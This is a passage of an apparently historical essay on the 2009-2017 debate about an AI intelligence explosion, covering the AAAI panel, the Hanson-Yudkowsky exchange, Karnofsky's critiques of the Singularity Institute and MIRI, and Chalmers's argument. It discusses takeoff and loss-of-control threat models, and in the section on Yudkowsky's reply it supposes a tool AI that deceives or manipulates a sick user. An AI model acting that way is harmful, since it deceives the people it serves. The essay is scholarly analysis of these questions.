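He was probably right about the economists. But his model leaves out diminishing returns, and much of Hanson's doubt was about them. If each doubling of speed takes twice as much research as the one before, the square disappears from the equation and growth becomes exponential again. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires measuring how much harder research gets, and in 2008 nobody had done this for minds that redesign themselves. Hanson was asking for concepts that a field had vetted, but no field had taken on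 that work.

### What the AAAI panel did

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They split into groups on the pace and control of AI, on shorter-term problems such as privacy and malicious software, and on ethics and law. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

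Under the terms of reference in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". In August, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Some newspaper readers may have had the opposite impression, because a July *New York Times* article in AAAI's list of coverage was headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

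The published reasons are weak support for so firm a conclusion. Horvitz and Selman complained that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwell on radical outcomes and overlook nearer ones. They described progress in AI as fairly smooth and said that researchers found it somewhat disappointing. These are decent reasons to think that human-level AI was a long way off in 2009, but they have little bearing on how fast AI would improve after reaching that level. A loop like Good's could start late and still run quickly.

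Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and to separate its possible forms, which they thought would help people estimate how likely each one was. The group nevertheless suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The interim report does not include that explanation. It describes the final report as still to come, and three years later an academic collection reprinted the interim version as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012).

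In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. Selman does not list any argument made to the panel among the causes. AAAI and Horvitz have since returned to the subject. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) records Horvitz discussing human-level AI with Stuart Russell and Holger Hoos.

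### The exchange on LessWrong

On 11 November 2009, a thread titled *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* opened for readers' questions on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky had helped to found. Hanson asked him there why most academic experts in the overlapping fields did not accept his main claims after considering his main arguments.

Yudkowsky disputed the premise and asked who, apart from Hanson, had considered them. Hanson said he was relying on informal conversations with people in AI and in the economics of long-run growth. He would not name them, and he warned that Yudkowsky could always define "understood enough" so strictly that nobody qualified. Yudkowsky knew of no other academic who had even tried, except the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues, and Bostrom did not particularly disagree with him. Later in the thread, Yudkowsky remembered two more,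 Steve Omohundro and Peter Cheeseman.

Hanson said that some members of the AAAI panel had surely considered the arguments to some degree. Yudkowsky had not looked closely at the panel's work, and assumed that his colleagues would have told him if it contained any serious analysis. Hanson then asked how much of Yudkowsky's writing a world-class AI expert would have to read before their disagreement needed explaining.

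Yudkowsky replied that it did not depend on the number of words. If someone replaced his feedback loop with a different one and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well, he would pay attention, whether or not they had read his work. He called this "modular analysis", meaning breaking a claim into parts and judging each separately. His example was a recent conference talk by the philosopher David Chalmers. He said that if Chalmers had reached different conclusions about takeoff, the parts he had analysed would have deserved a serious reply. Yudkowsky expected most academics to make snap judgements, which he felt little need to explain.

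Hanson replied to Yudkowsky by quoting the interim report. It said the panel had reviewed earlier writing on computers that design more intelligent computers, so Hanson argued that its members could hardly have missed the idea that the rate of improvement might depend on how intelligent the system already was. Yudkowsky answered that he saw no arguments listed. He respected Horvitz, but was surprised that Hanson, usually a cynic about academics, expected careful work from people who stood to lose status by taking a silly-sounding subject seriously. He said authorities should have to show their reasoning, even if perfect reasoners would not need to ask for it.

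Hanson found this too convenient. Yudkowsky had not written up his key arguments compactly, in standard terminology, and submitted them to standard journals, and he had not asked any of the panellists for their reasons. Hanson thought it looked like "a status pissing contest", in which each side waits for the other to ask and neither has to answer. He also thought that world-class AI researchers almost surely knew something about the future of AI that Yudkowsky did not, and that calling them outsiders to the subject was hubris.

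Yudkowsky agreed that Daphne Koller, a leading researcher on probabilistic models, knew more than he did about the future of her own techniques, but he didn't see what followed from that. He had said only that experts in narrow AI probably formed their views of an intelligence explosion without much analysis, and he would drop that assumption as soon as he saw the analysis. He had never said that no expert could know anything relevant. He thought people talked nonsense in this field by default, as he had in his own first years, so everybody had to show some of their reasoning.

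Hanson closed by asking Yudkowsky to describe the dispute as it would look to a neutral, intelligent stranger who knew only each side's credentials and how much effort each had put into the subject and into engaging the other. Hanson argued that if such a stranger would be far less confident than Yudkowsky, then Yudkowsky must think he had hidden information, for instance that his arguments were much more persuasive than they looked to outsiders. He asked why, in that case, the usual signs of a persuasive argument had not become visible to outsiders.

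In May 2010, six months after this exchange, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry* mentioned that Hanson put the probability of a hard takeoff below 1%. Another replied that this placed him at one extreme among skilled reasoners with no career at stake in the answer. Hanson pointed to the AAAI panel again and added that most economists he had talked to were much more sceptical than he was. People sometimes treat his remark about economists as part of the earlier exchange, but he did not address it to Yudkowsky.

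### Aumann's theorem

Yudkowsky could not easily dismiss disagreement, because he had endorsed the principle that two rationalists should not agree to disagree. He wrote in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, one of his posts from the 2008 debate, that he and Hanson both held this view. The principle comes from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann considered two people who start from the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. He proved that if their present probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

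The proof considers two people, Ann and Bob. Ann's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups of states she cannot tell apart. Bob's information sorts them into different groups. M is the set of states consistent with their common knowledge. M consists of whole groups of Ann's, and her probability for the claim is the same number, p, in each of them, since otherwise p would not be common knowledge. The probability of the claim over all of M is an average of these, so it is also p. But M also consists of whole groups of Bob's, so by the same reasoning this probability equals Bob's number, q, and therefore p = q.

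Two people can reach agreement without revealing their evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50% that a takeoff would be fast. Ann sees evidence that is four times as likely if takeoff would be fast as if it would be slow, and goes to 80%. Bob independently sees evidence that is one and a half times as likely if it would be slow as if it would be fast, and goes to 40%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The combined odds of a fast takeoff are 4 × 2/3, or 8 to 3, so both end up at about 73%.

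Yudkowsky said he would worry about Aumann's agreement theorem if the other side knew his arguments, took them seriously and felt the burden of changing his mind. He had tried exchanging and updating probabilities with Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, and had also tried it a couple of times at a LessWrong meeting. He said the AAAI panellists had no idea that he existed.

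He was right that the theorem does not cover his case, since the panel had published no probability and did not know his. The theorem also assumes that people draw every consequence of what they know, and such people would learn nothing from an argument like Good's. Two ordinary people can disagree simply because only one of them has thought it through. Hanson had argued in a 2003 paper that this excuse is weaker than it sounds, because people who keep disagreeing for that reason must also disagree about the average size of their errors.

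None of this is a reason for Yudkowsky to ignore the panel, though. Suppose that Ann hears Bob's 40% but Bob has never heard of Ann. Bob stays at 40%. Ann should still move to 73%, because she can infer the same thing about Bob's evidence from his number whether or not he knows hers. She can disregard Bob only if his opinion has no basis, or is based on things she has already taken into account. So the panel's ignorance of Yudkowsky was irrelevant, and his case for dismissing the panel had to rest on the claim that its members had made a snap judgement.

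The panel's members had at least met the idea of a self-improving machine, as Hanson said, and they had spent months on their discussions, though the intelligence explosion was one topic among many. Selman's recollection suggests that they reacted partly to the tone of the warnings and to who was giving them. Their years of trying to make AI systems work had also given them knowledge that Yudkowsky lacked, which should have influenced his view of how far off human-level AI was. Their expertise was much less relevant to the speed of a takeoff, and the chairs' summary gives no sign that they had looked at how research effort turns into progress. Yudkowsky had no measurements of this either, which is a reason for doubting his confidence as well as theirs.

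### A bar that only allies clear

Hanson turned the argument into an essay, *Contrarian Excuses*. He wrote that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that an honest contrarian should admit that neutral outsiders ought to give them a lower probability. One excuse he attacked was that few people who study a contrarian view disagree with it. He argued that critics have less patience than advocates for reading what advocates write. If some critics read it all and remain unconvinced, the advocates can write more, or complain that the critics know too little mathematics.

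The effect can be large even if nobody cheats. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 50 find a fast takeoff plausible at first sight. Forty per cent of those 50 go on to study the arguments, but only 1% of the other 950 do, and nobody changes their mind. About 20 believers and 10 sceptics then know the arguments, so two-thirds of the people who know them accept them, even though 95% of all the researchers find a fast takeoff implausible. A LessWrong commenter made this point about actual specialists in AI risk, nearly all of whom, he thought, had been believers before they knew the arguments. It would be more useful to know how many people changed their minds after studying the arguments, and in which direction.

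In the May 2010 thread, Hanson's opponent set aside people who had spent years becoming general AI researchers, because they had a stake in the answer. He also wanted to check that any philosopher or economist with an opinion had learned the basics of what those researchers know. Hanson observed that this left only amateurs of general AI, such as his opponent. A third commenter defended a lower threshold, which would disqualify anyone, whatever their titles, who says AI will never do something it already does.

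Yudkowsky's own standard was better than this. He asked critics to analyse the problem, which they could do without reading hundreds of pages of blog posts. He also applied the standard against his own side. He gave no weight to Cheeseman's view that Hanson's position was implausible, because Cheeseman had heard the position only from Yudkowsky. Hanson plainly met the standard, since he had read the arguments closely and still disagreed. But in the 2009 thread Vassar explained disagreement like Hanson's mainly by an attraction to libertarianism, which made a single controlling system sound too evil to accept. If people in a movement explain away even the critics who have read their arguments, it is hard to see what a critic could do to be taken seriously.

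It is also somewhat unclear whose view counts as the standard one that a contrarian departs from. *Is my view contrarian?*, a later LessWrong post that takes up Hanson's essay, opens with the question of when people should consider their view contrarian. The panel was a sample of AI researchers, but the relevant specialists on the returns to research would have been growth economists, and the only evidence of their opinion in 2010 was Hanson's report of his conversations.

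### Who should have asked whom

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's talk of status was slightly silly. If Horvitz came to him with questions, Yudkowsky would send him a chapter he had written for a volume Bostrom co-edited, then take as long as he needed to organize the blog posts. He had talked with Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and would have been glad to discuss takeoff, but he expected that trying to get senior researchers' attention would take a huge effort and probably fail.

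That is a fair estimate of the effort it would have taken to persuade them, but asking for their reasons would have taken much less. The panel had suggested sharing its rationale with the public, and a web page listed its members' names and gave an email address for comments. Even without Hanson's theory about status, there was reason for Yudkowsky to send a short letter asking which step of the argument they rejected. They might well not have answered, but silence after a direct question would have been better evidence for his view of the panel than his prior was.

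The chapter also weakens Hanson's complaint somewhat, since it gave busy researchers something short to read. It was not a journal article, though, and another commenter told Yudkowsky bluntly that no academic would dig through a blog for answers that belonged in a paper. Yudkowsky's longer technical treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, followed in 2013, but his own institute published it.

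The panel had less excuse than Yudkowsky. Its members proposed to use the authority of a scientific society to reassure the public about a possibility that some of them thought still needed a definition. They owed their readers the argument for that reassurance, whether or not anyone had written to them. Hanson asked much more of Yudkowsky than of the panel, perhaps because Yudkowsky was available to answer.

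A commenter on the thread listed ways in which a panel's joint statement could differ from what its members believed. Members might fear losing funding if they agreed with a popular scare. Those who found the argument plausible might keep quiet, or the chairs might leave out their opinion. All this is possible, but *Contrarian Excuses* points out that anyone can draw up an equally good list for contrarians, who also have donors and reputations to think of. Another commenter promptly did so, suggesting that the Singularity Institute talked up the danger to raise money.

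A decade later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that for most problems one should expect to wait until they appear in substantial form, though there could be exceptions. Someone who holds that view can consider the panel's brevity a sensible use of its time, but cannot then give its conclusion the weight of a thorough study.

### The cryonics objection

A commenter called komponisto applied Hanson's question to Hanson's own support for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Most biologists reject or ignore cryonics, but Hanson and Yudkowsky both favour it, and Hanson's contribution to the debate volume on the subject is titled "We Agree: Get Froze". According to komponisto, most biologists had never given cryonics much thought and took it for some kind of cult. Komponisto asked why, if Hanson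 could see that their disagreement was mostly unawareness, he did not say the same of AI researchers and the intelligence explosion.

Hanson answered that cryonics was another good case for asking what an outsider should think, and that "they laughed at Galileo too" is a weak argument for any contrarian view. His position is consistent, since he can believe in cryonics on private grounds and admit that a stranger should doubt him. But Yudkowsky can say the same about takeoff, which makes Hanson's question about the neutral observer a much weaker criticism of Yudkowsky's own belief. The criticism still applies to anyone who expects strangers to be convinced.

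Someone who gives revival a one-in-twenty chance may still think cryonics is worth the price, so signing up does not necessarily mean disagreeing with the biologists about the odds. Similarly, the participant who cited Hanson's figure of under 1% for a hard takeoff said that research was warranted anyway, because the outcome would be so bad. Hanson objected to high confidence, but he says in *Contrarian Excuses* that even a discounted contrarian view may be probable enough to investigate.

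*Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson's review of a later book by Yudkowsky, describes when it makes sense to overrule official advice. He writes that drivers with a map can often do better than motorway signs, because officials placate residents who want less traffic on their streets. That is a specific reason to distrust the signs, and a stranger can check it. There may be a similar reason to distrust cryobiologists on cryonics. In a later thread, a LessWrong commenter quoted an account of a cryonics presentation at a meeting of the Society for Cryobiology, after which the society's officers worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room. The commenter's opponent replied that cryobiologists kept their distance because they thought cryonics was scientific nonsense, and the same account mostly describes that view. With AI takeoff, too, outsiders have trouble telling whether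 experts are embarrassed by the idea or honestly disbelieve it.

Komponisto suggested that laypeople look at who associates with the contrarian. He had found Yudkowsky through the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of recommended blogs, and took him seriously because Yudkowsky shared a blog with Hanson and Bostrom. Hanson thought such associations were far from enough reason to expect academics to write detailed rebuttals. They are some evidence that Yudkowsky was worth reading, but very little evidence that he was right about takeoff, since Hanson, the best-known of those associates, thought he was wrong.

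### Academic evaluation as a test

Yudkowsky later wrote, more strongly, that evaluation by academics is a terrible test for claims that do not come with overwhelming evidence. He said that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics would all fail it, and that until recently the idea that a high-carbohydrate diet might be bad for you would have failed too. He did not expect the case about AI to pass such a test before the end of the world, and did not think it had to.

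One reader replied that Yudkowsky was making his opponents' case for them. Someone who doubts cryonics will conclude from that list that the test works rather well. Showing that a test gives wrong answers requires cases where the right answer is known, and most of Yudkowsky's examples were still unresolved. A defender offered continental drift instead. His opponent answered that people keep citing drift because they have so few other examples, and that scientists are nearly always right when they reject something out of hand. He added that even a true claim may for a time look exactly like a fake, and that it is then rational to treat it as one.

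Yudkowsky's point about timing is harder to dismiss. If a takeoff lasted weeks, overwhelming evidence for it might arrive only with the event, so waiting for academic agreement would mean never preparing. That is a good reason to examine the argument for a fast takeoff early, but it doesn't make the argument more likely to be sound, because the same reasoning applies to every prediction of sudden disaster.

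A critic in that thread asked how anyone could judge these claims if academic agreement was unreliable and a doctorate in AI was, as Yudkowsky had once joked, worse than useless. Several people told him to learn to program. One, a trained computer scientist, said he had started out sceptical of the Singularity Institute's claims, had used his training to check them against the research, and had found them basically correct, except for Yudkowsky's claim that there would be an intelligence explosion.

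## A donor weighs missing endorsements: Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky had to decide how much the missing endorsements should matter to donors. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. GiveWell (2010) published his early view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He still did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

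### What he asked for in 2011

When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff, he told them that his own intuitions hardly mattered because he knew so little about AI research. He relied instead on people who should know more than he did. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed, for much the same reasons he did.

The staff named two impressive supporters. One was the investor Peter Thiel, who had given $250,000 over the previous year, about half of what the institute spent. The other was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. Neither man was an AI researcher. GiveWell (2011) later released an exchange in which Tallinn quoted a specialist, Moshe Looks of Google, who had told AI developers at a conference that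 they really should listen to Yudkowsky. The quote does not show which of Yudkowsky's claims Looks accepted.

Karnofsky also wanted achievements that outsiders could check, such as patents or commercial products. He reasoned that if the staff had rare insight, they should be able to do something that many people had tried and few had managed. The staff replied that releasing knowledge useful for building AI could be dangerous. He suggested working in areas he considered harmless, such as speech recognition and translation. But translation research did produce knowledge useful for building AI. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation devised the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

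### The critique of May 2012

The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals reasonably in harmony with what humans want, before anyone built such an AI. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) raised three objections to this plan.

Karnofsky thought the chance of catastrophe from a supposedly Friendly AI would be above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most able and experienced people had checked the proof of its Friendliness. The proof could contain an error or prove the wrong thing, and cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice. He believed that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

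He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and only displays the best one. An "agent" makes the same kind of calculation but then carries out the best action itself. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and he thought a tool could help people make an agent safe. This was partly an answer to Good's loop, since a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and then stop. He added that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" in software so far.

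Karnofsky's last objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. He argued that its theory would matter mainly if AI jumped abruptly to superhuman ability. If specialised systems improved step by step instead, they would change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He wrote that nobody seemed to have argued publicly for the jump, and that the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, which he believed he had read, had little relevance to his objections. This is hard to accept, since much of that debate was about whether one AI could make such a jump.

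Karnofsky raised the missing endorsements in a separate part of the essay, where he judged the institute as an organisation. He reasoned that such enormous claims, if argued well, should have won the institute more impressive supporters. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil backed it, but he gathered from their talks that neither agreed with its specific views. The staff seemed to him to consider themselves unusually rational without the achievements to show for it. When others rejected their arguments, they often blamed those people's reasoning instead of re-examining their own. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

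Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high. He rejected this argument, as did the institute's own leading figures. But he described several things that could change his mind:

- He would read up to 50,000 words of replies, provided that the institute officially approved them.
- He wanted clear answers to his three objections, or a change in the institute's position.
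- More impressive endorsements would count. Public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil that specifically backed the institute's arguments would move him somewhat.
- Achievements that outsiders could recognise would also count, particularly commercially viable ones.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, commented on a draft. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never addressed in clear writing, which Karnofsky counted in the institute's favour. He also conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get them. This considerably weakens Karnofsky's inference, because experts seldom endorse an argument nobody has asked them to consider. The institute had by then won court judgments against two former employees over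 the theft and tightened its financial controls. Its approved replies used about 14,000 of the 50,000 words.

Muehlhauser denied that the case for worrying about AI depended on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that preparing for this might take a long time. An expert could therefore support the institute's mission but reject its best-known forecast.

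In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky addressed the second objection. He argued that someone has to write the mathematics that picks a tool's suggestions, and that this can go wrong even if the tool sounds safe when described in English. If the program is designed to make its user believe accurate things, it might tell a sick man that he will certainly die soon, because he will then kill himself and the prediction will come true. If it is designed to bring about good outcomes, it might deceive him for his own good. Avoiding such failures would require much the same specialists as an agent would. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software already acts without a user's approval. Cars apply stability control automatically, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

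Yudkowsky was right about where the technology was going. Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that developers would be pushed to turn tools into agents, and AI companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. Yudkowsky's defence of the institute's silence on tool AI is also reasonable. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had all thought about the future of AI without settling on tools as the obvious answer, so the institute had no special reason to discuss them first.

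Other readers objected to the demand for endorsements. They argued that donors would not need GiveWell if they could find the best charities by following prestige. They also argued that an evaluator that waits for eminent supporters will mostly recommend ideas that are already safe to support, and will encourage charities to spend their time impressing people. One answer is that some endorsements are more informative than others. Donors learn little about a malaria charity from a celebrity's photograph with children, but a lot from a leading epidemiologist's approval of its methods, and Karnofsky wanted something like the latter. This answer works if the field has an equivalent of epidemiologists, and in 2012 he assumed that it did.

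### Why he changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the project would place a larger bet on this cause that year than on any other. In September he made his change of view public in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016).

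A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, says that Karnofsky had once considered the missing endorsements the most important fact about the institute. He had assumed that any topic this important would have recognised experts, and that if they did not endorse the institute's views, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that these counterarguments related to his own distinction between tools and agents.

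He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, without concrete reasons for dismissing it. The next year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it.

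They did neither. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in giving AI systems the right values. Karnofsky read the critics and found them unconvincing, and saw none of them use his distinction between tools and agents. Friends told him that many of the points in Bostrom's book were new to their colleagues. He thought the open letter that followed a conference in early 2015 was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but what he heard about the discussions there convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that in future he would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument.

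This was a sensible test of what the experts' silence meant, because a prominent book gives experts a reason to present any rebuttal they have. But Karnofsky also judged the quality of the rebuttals, and he was growing closer to the people whose views he was judging. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he acknowledges that his changing social circle was a minor influence. Learning that experts had never studied an argument also only removes their silence as evidence against it, and he still needed evidence in its favour to accept it.

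Some of that evidence came from AI research. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, which may make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, according to Open Philanthropy's account. Deep learning's neural networks were also very hard to inspect, whereas Karnofsky had expected a tool to show its reasoning. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive. His account does not list Yudkowsky's reply among the causes, although Yudkowsky had made a similar case against tools in that reply three years earlier.

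The institute's arguments had therefore changed little between Karnofsky's rejection and acceptance of the cause. The main influences on him were the progress of deep learning and what he learned about why experts had been silent. Russell's endorsement also helped, although Russell had agreed that there was a problem with AI's values, not that a takeoff would take days or weeks. It is hard to tell how much *Superintelligence* owed its reception to better writing and how much to its author's post at Oxford. Either way, its success suggests that Hanson was right to advise Yudkowsky to write for academics.

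### The review of 2016

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and turned to full-time technical research. Karnofsky had accepted that AI was dangerous but still did not know whether this research was any good, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about programs that reason reliably about programs like themselves.

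Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the papers so that two of them read each one. Amodei had also commented on a draft of the 2012 critique and later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

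The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was one paper that its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy judged that the results as a whole were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

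MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research, though good reviews would have been strong evidence for it. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic. His optimism could reflect deeper understanding, or the self-selection among an idea's students that Hanson had complained about.

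Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) said this was the largest grant it had received. Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. It credited MIRI for writing in depth about the problem of AI's values as early as 2001, when few others did, and wanted some researchers to focus on how standard approaches might fail. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

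One of its reservations concerned how MIRI communicated. It believed that MIRI's lack of diplomacy had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. This may explain some of the expert silence that Karnofsky had once taken as a sign of hidden counterarguments.

The review also supports part of his 2012 critique. He had predicted that the institute's theory would probably prove irrelevant, and his advisers thought much the same of its successor if deep learning succeeded quickly, as it has. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky said AI safety had moved from frustrating conceptual work to engineering problems where researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. He later judged that he had been wrong about the importance of the cause, but he had good reason to doubt the research.

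### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017 a machine-learning researcher gave a very positive review of "logical induction", one of the five results. MIRI had not yet written it up when the outside reviewers did their work. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For instance, a computer that has not calculated a distant digit of π should eventually assign each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, and guarantees that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

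Open Philanthropy (2017) described the unnamed reviewer as interested in AI safety and widely regarded in machine learning as outstanding. It had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Largely because of this review, it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. This came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual sum it had refused in 2016. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, because of most of its advisers' opinions and arguments.

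A single favourable review is weak evidence if a donor has looked hard for one. If one qualified researcher in ten would admire such work whatever its merits, a donor who consults ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one admirer. But Open Philanthropy concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. That can be enough to justify a grant if a donor expects a few great successes to make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field by then, so this one was less likely to look like an outsized endorsement. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports that Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years.

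The reviewer endorsed a theorem about betting on unproved statements, which has no bearing on how quickly AI would improve once it could do its own research. Someone could admire the theorem while thinking an intelligence explosion impossible. The review did provide some of what Karnofsky had asked for in 2011, an achievement that a qualified outsider found impressive. It was therefore a reason to think better of MIRI's researchers, and perhaps to read their other arguments with more care. But Yudkowsky, who had made the forecast, did not co-write the logical induction paper, so the review is little evidence of his general ability.

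## Taking the argument to journals: Chalmers, Cowen's challenge and Growiec's rejections

In 2009 Hanson told Yudkowsky to write up his main arguments compactly and send them to standard journals. The philosopher David Chalmers, already well known for his work on consciousness, did something similar a year later. He had spoken at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference in New York, and Yudkowsky had praised the talk as the kind of analysis he would have to answer. Chalmers developed the talk into *The Singularity* (2010), which fills nearly sixty pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

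### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

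If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. Each premise is conditional on there being no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. A reader could therefore accept the argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

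For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. The brain also seems to be a machine that engineers could in principle copy. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, and copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy smarter. Learning algorithms usually leave room for improvement, and Chalmers expected that people would either build AI with an extendible method or find one soon afterwards.

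Good's loop supplies the third premise. Chalmers identifies the assumption that the loop needs and calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says this is the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. Perhaps a 10% gain in one generation leads to a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement is then

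1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …

which never exceeds about 1.21. The machines would end up about a fifth more intelligent than the first of them, however many generations followed. If every generation instead gained 10%, the machines would pass a hundred times the starting level after 49 generations.

These percentages assume that intelligence has a natural scale. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He also offers a version that doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires an ability that helps its owner build systems with more of it, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. The first might be programming and the second some kind of reasoning. Critics therefore don't refute him by denying that intelligence is a single thing. They can still ask which abilities would rise with programming, and Chalmers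 finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

Chalmers thought academics had neglected the subject perhaps because it seemed so speculative. A lack of credentials cannot fully explain the neglect, since Good was an eminent academic and his article was still little appreciated at the time. Most of the later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers acknowledged that people there had already discussed his main themes many times. He contributed the numbered premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false.

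### Twenty-six replies and a later rejection

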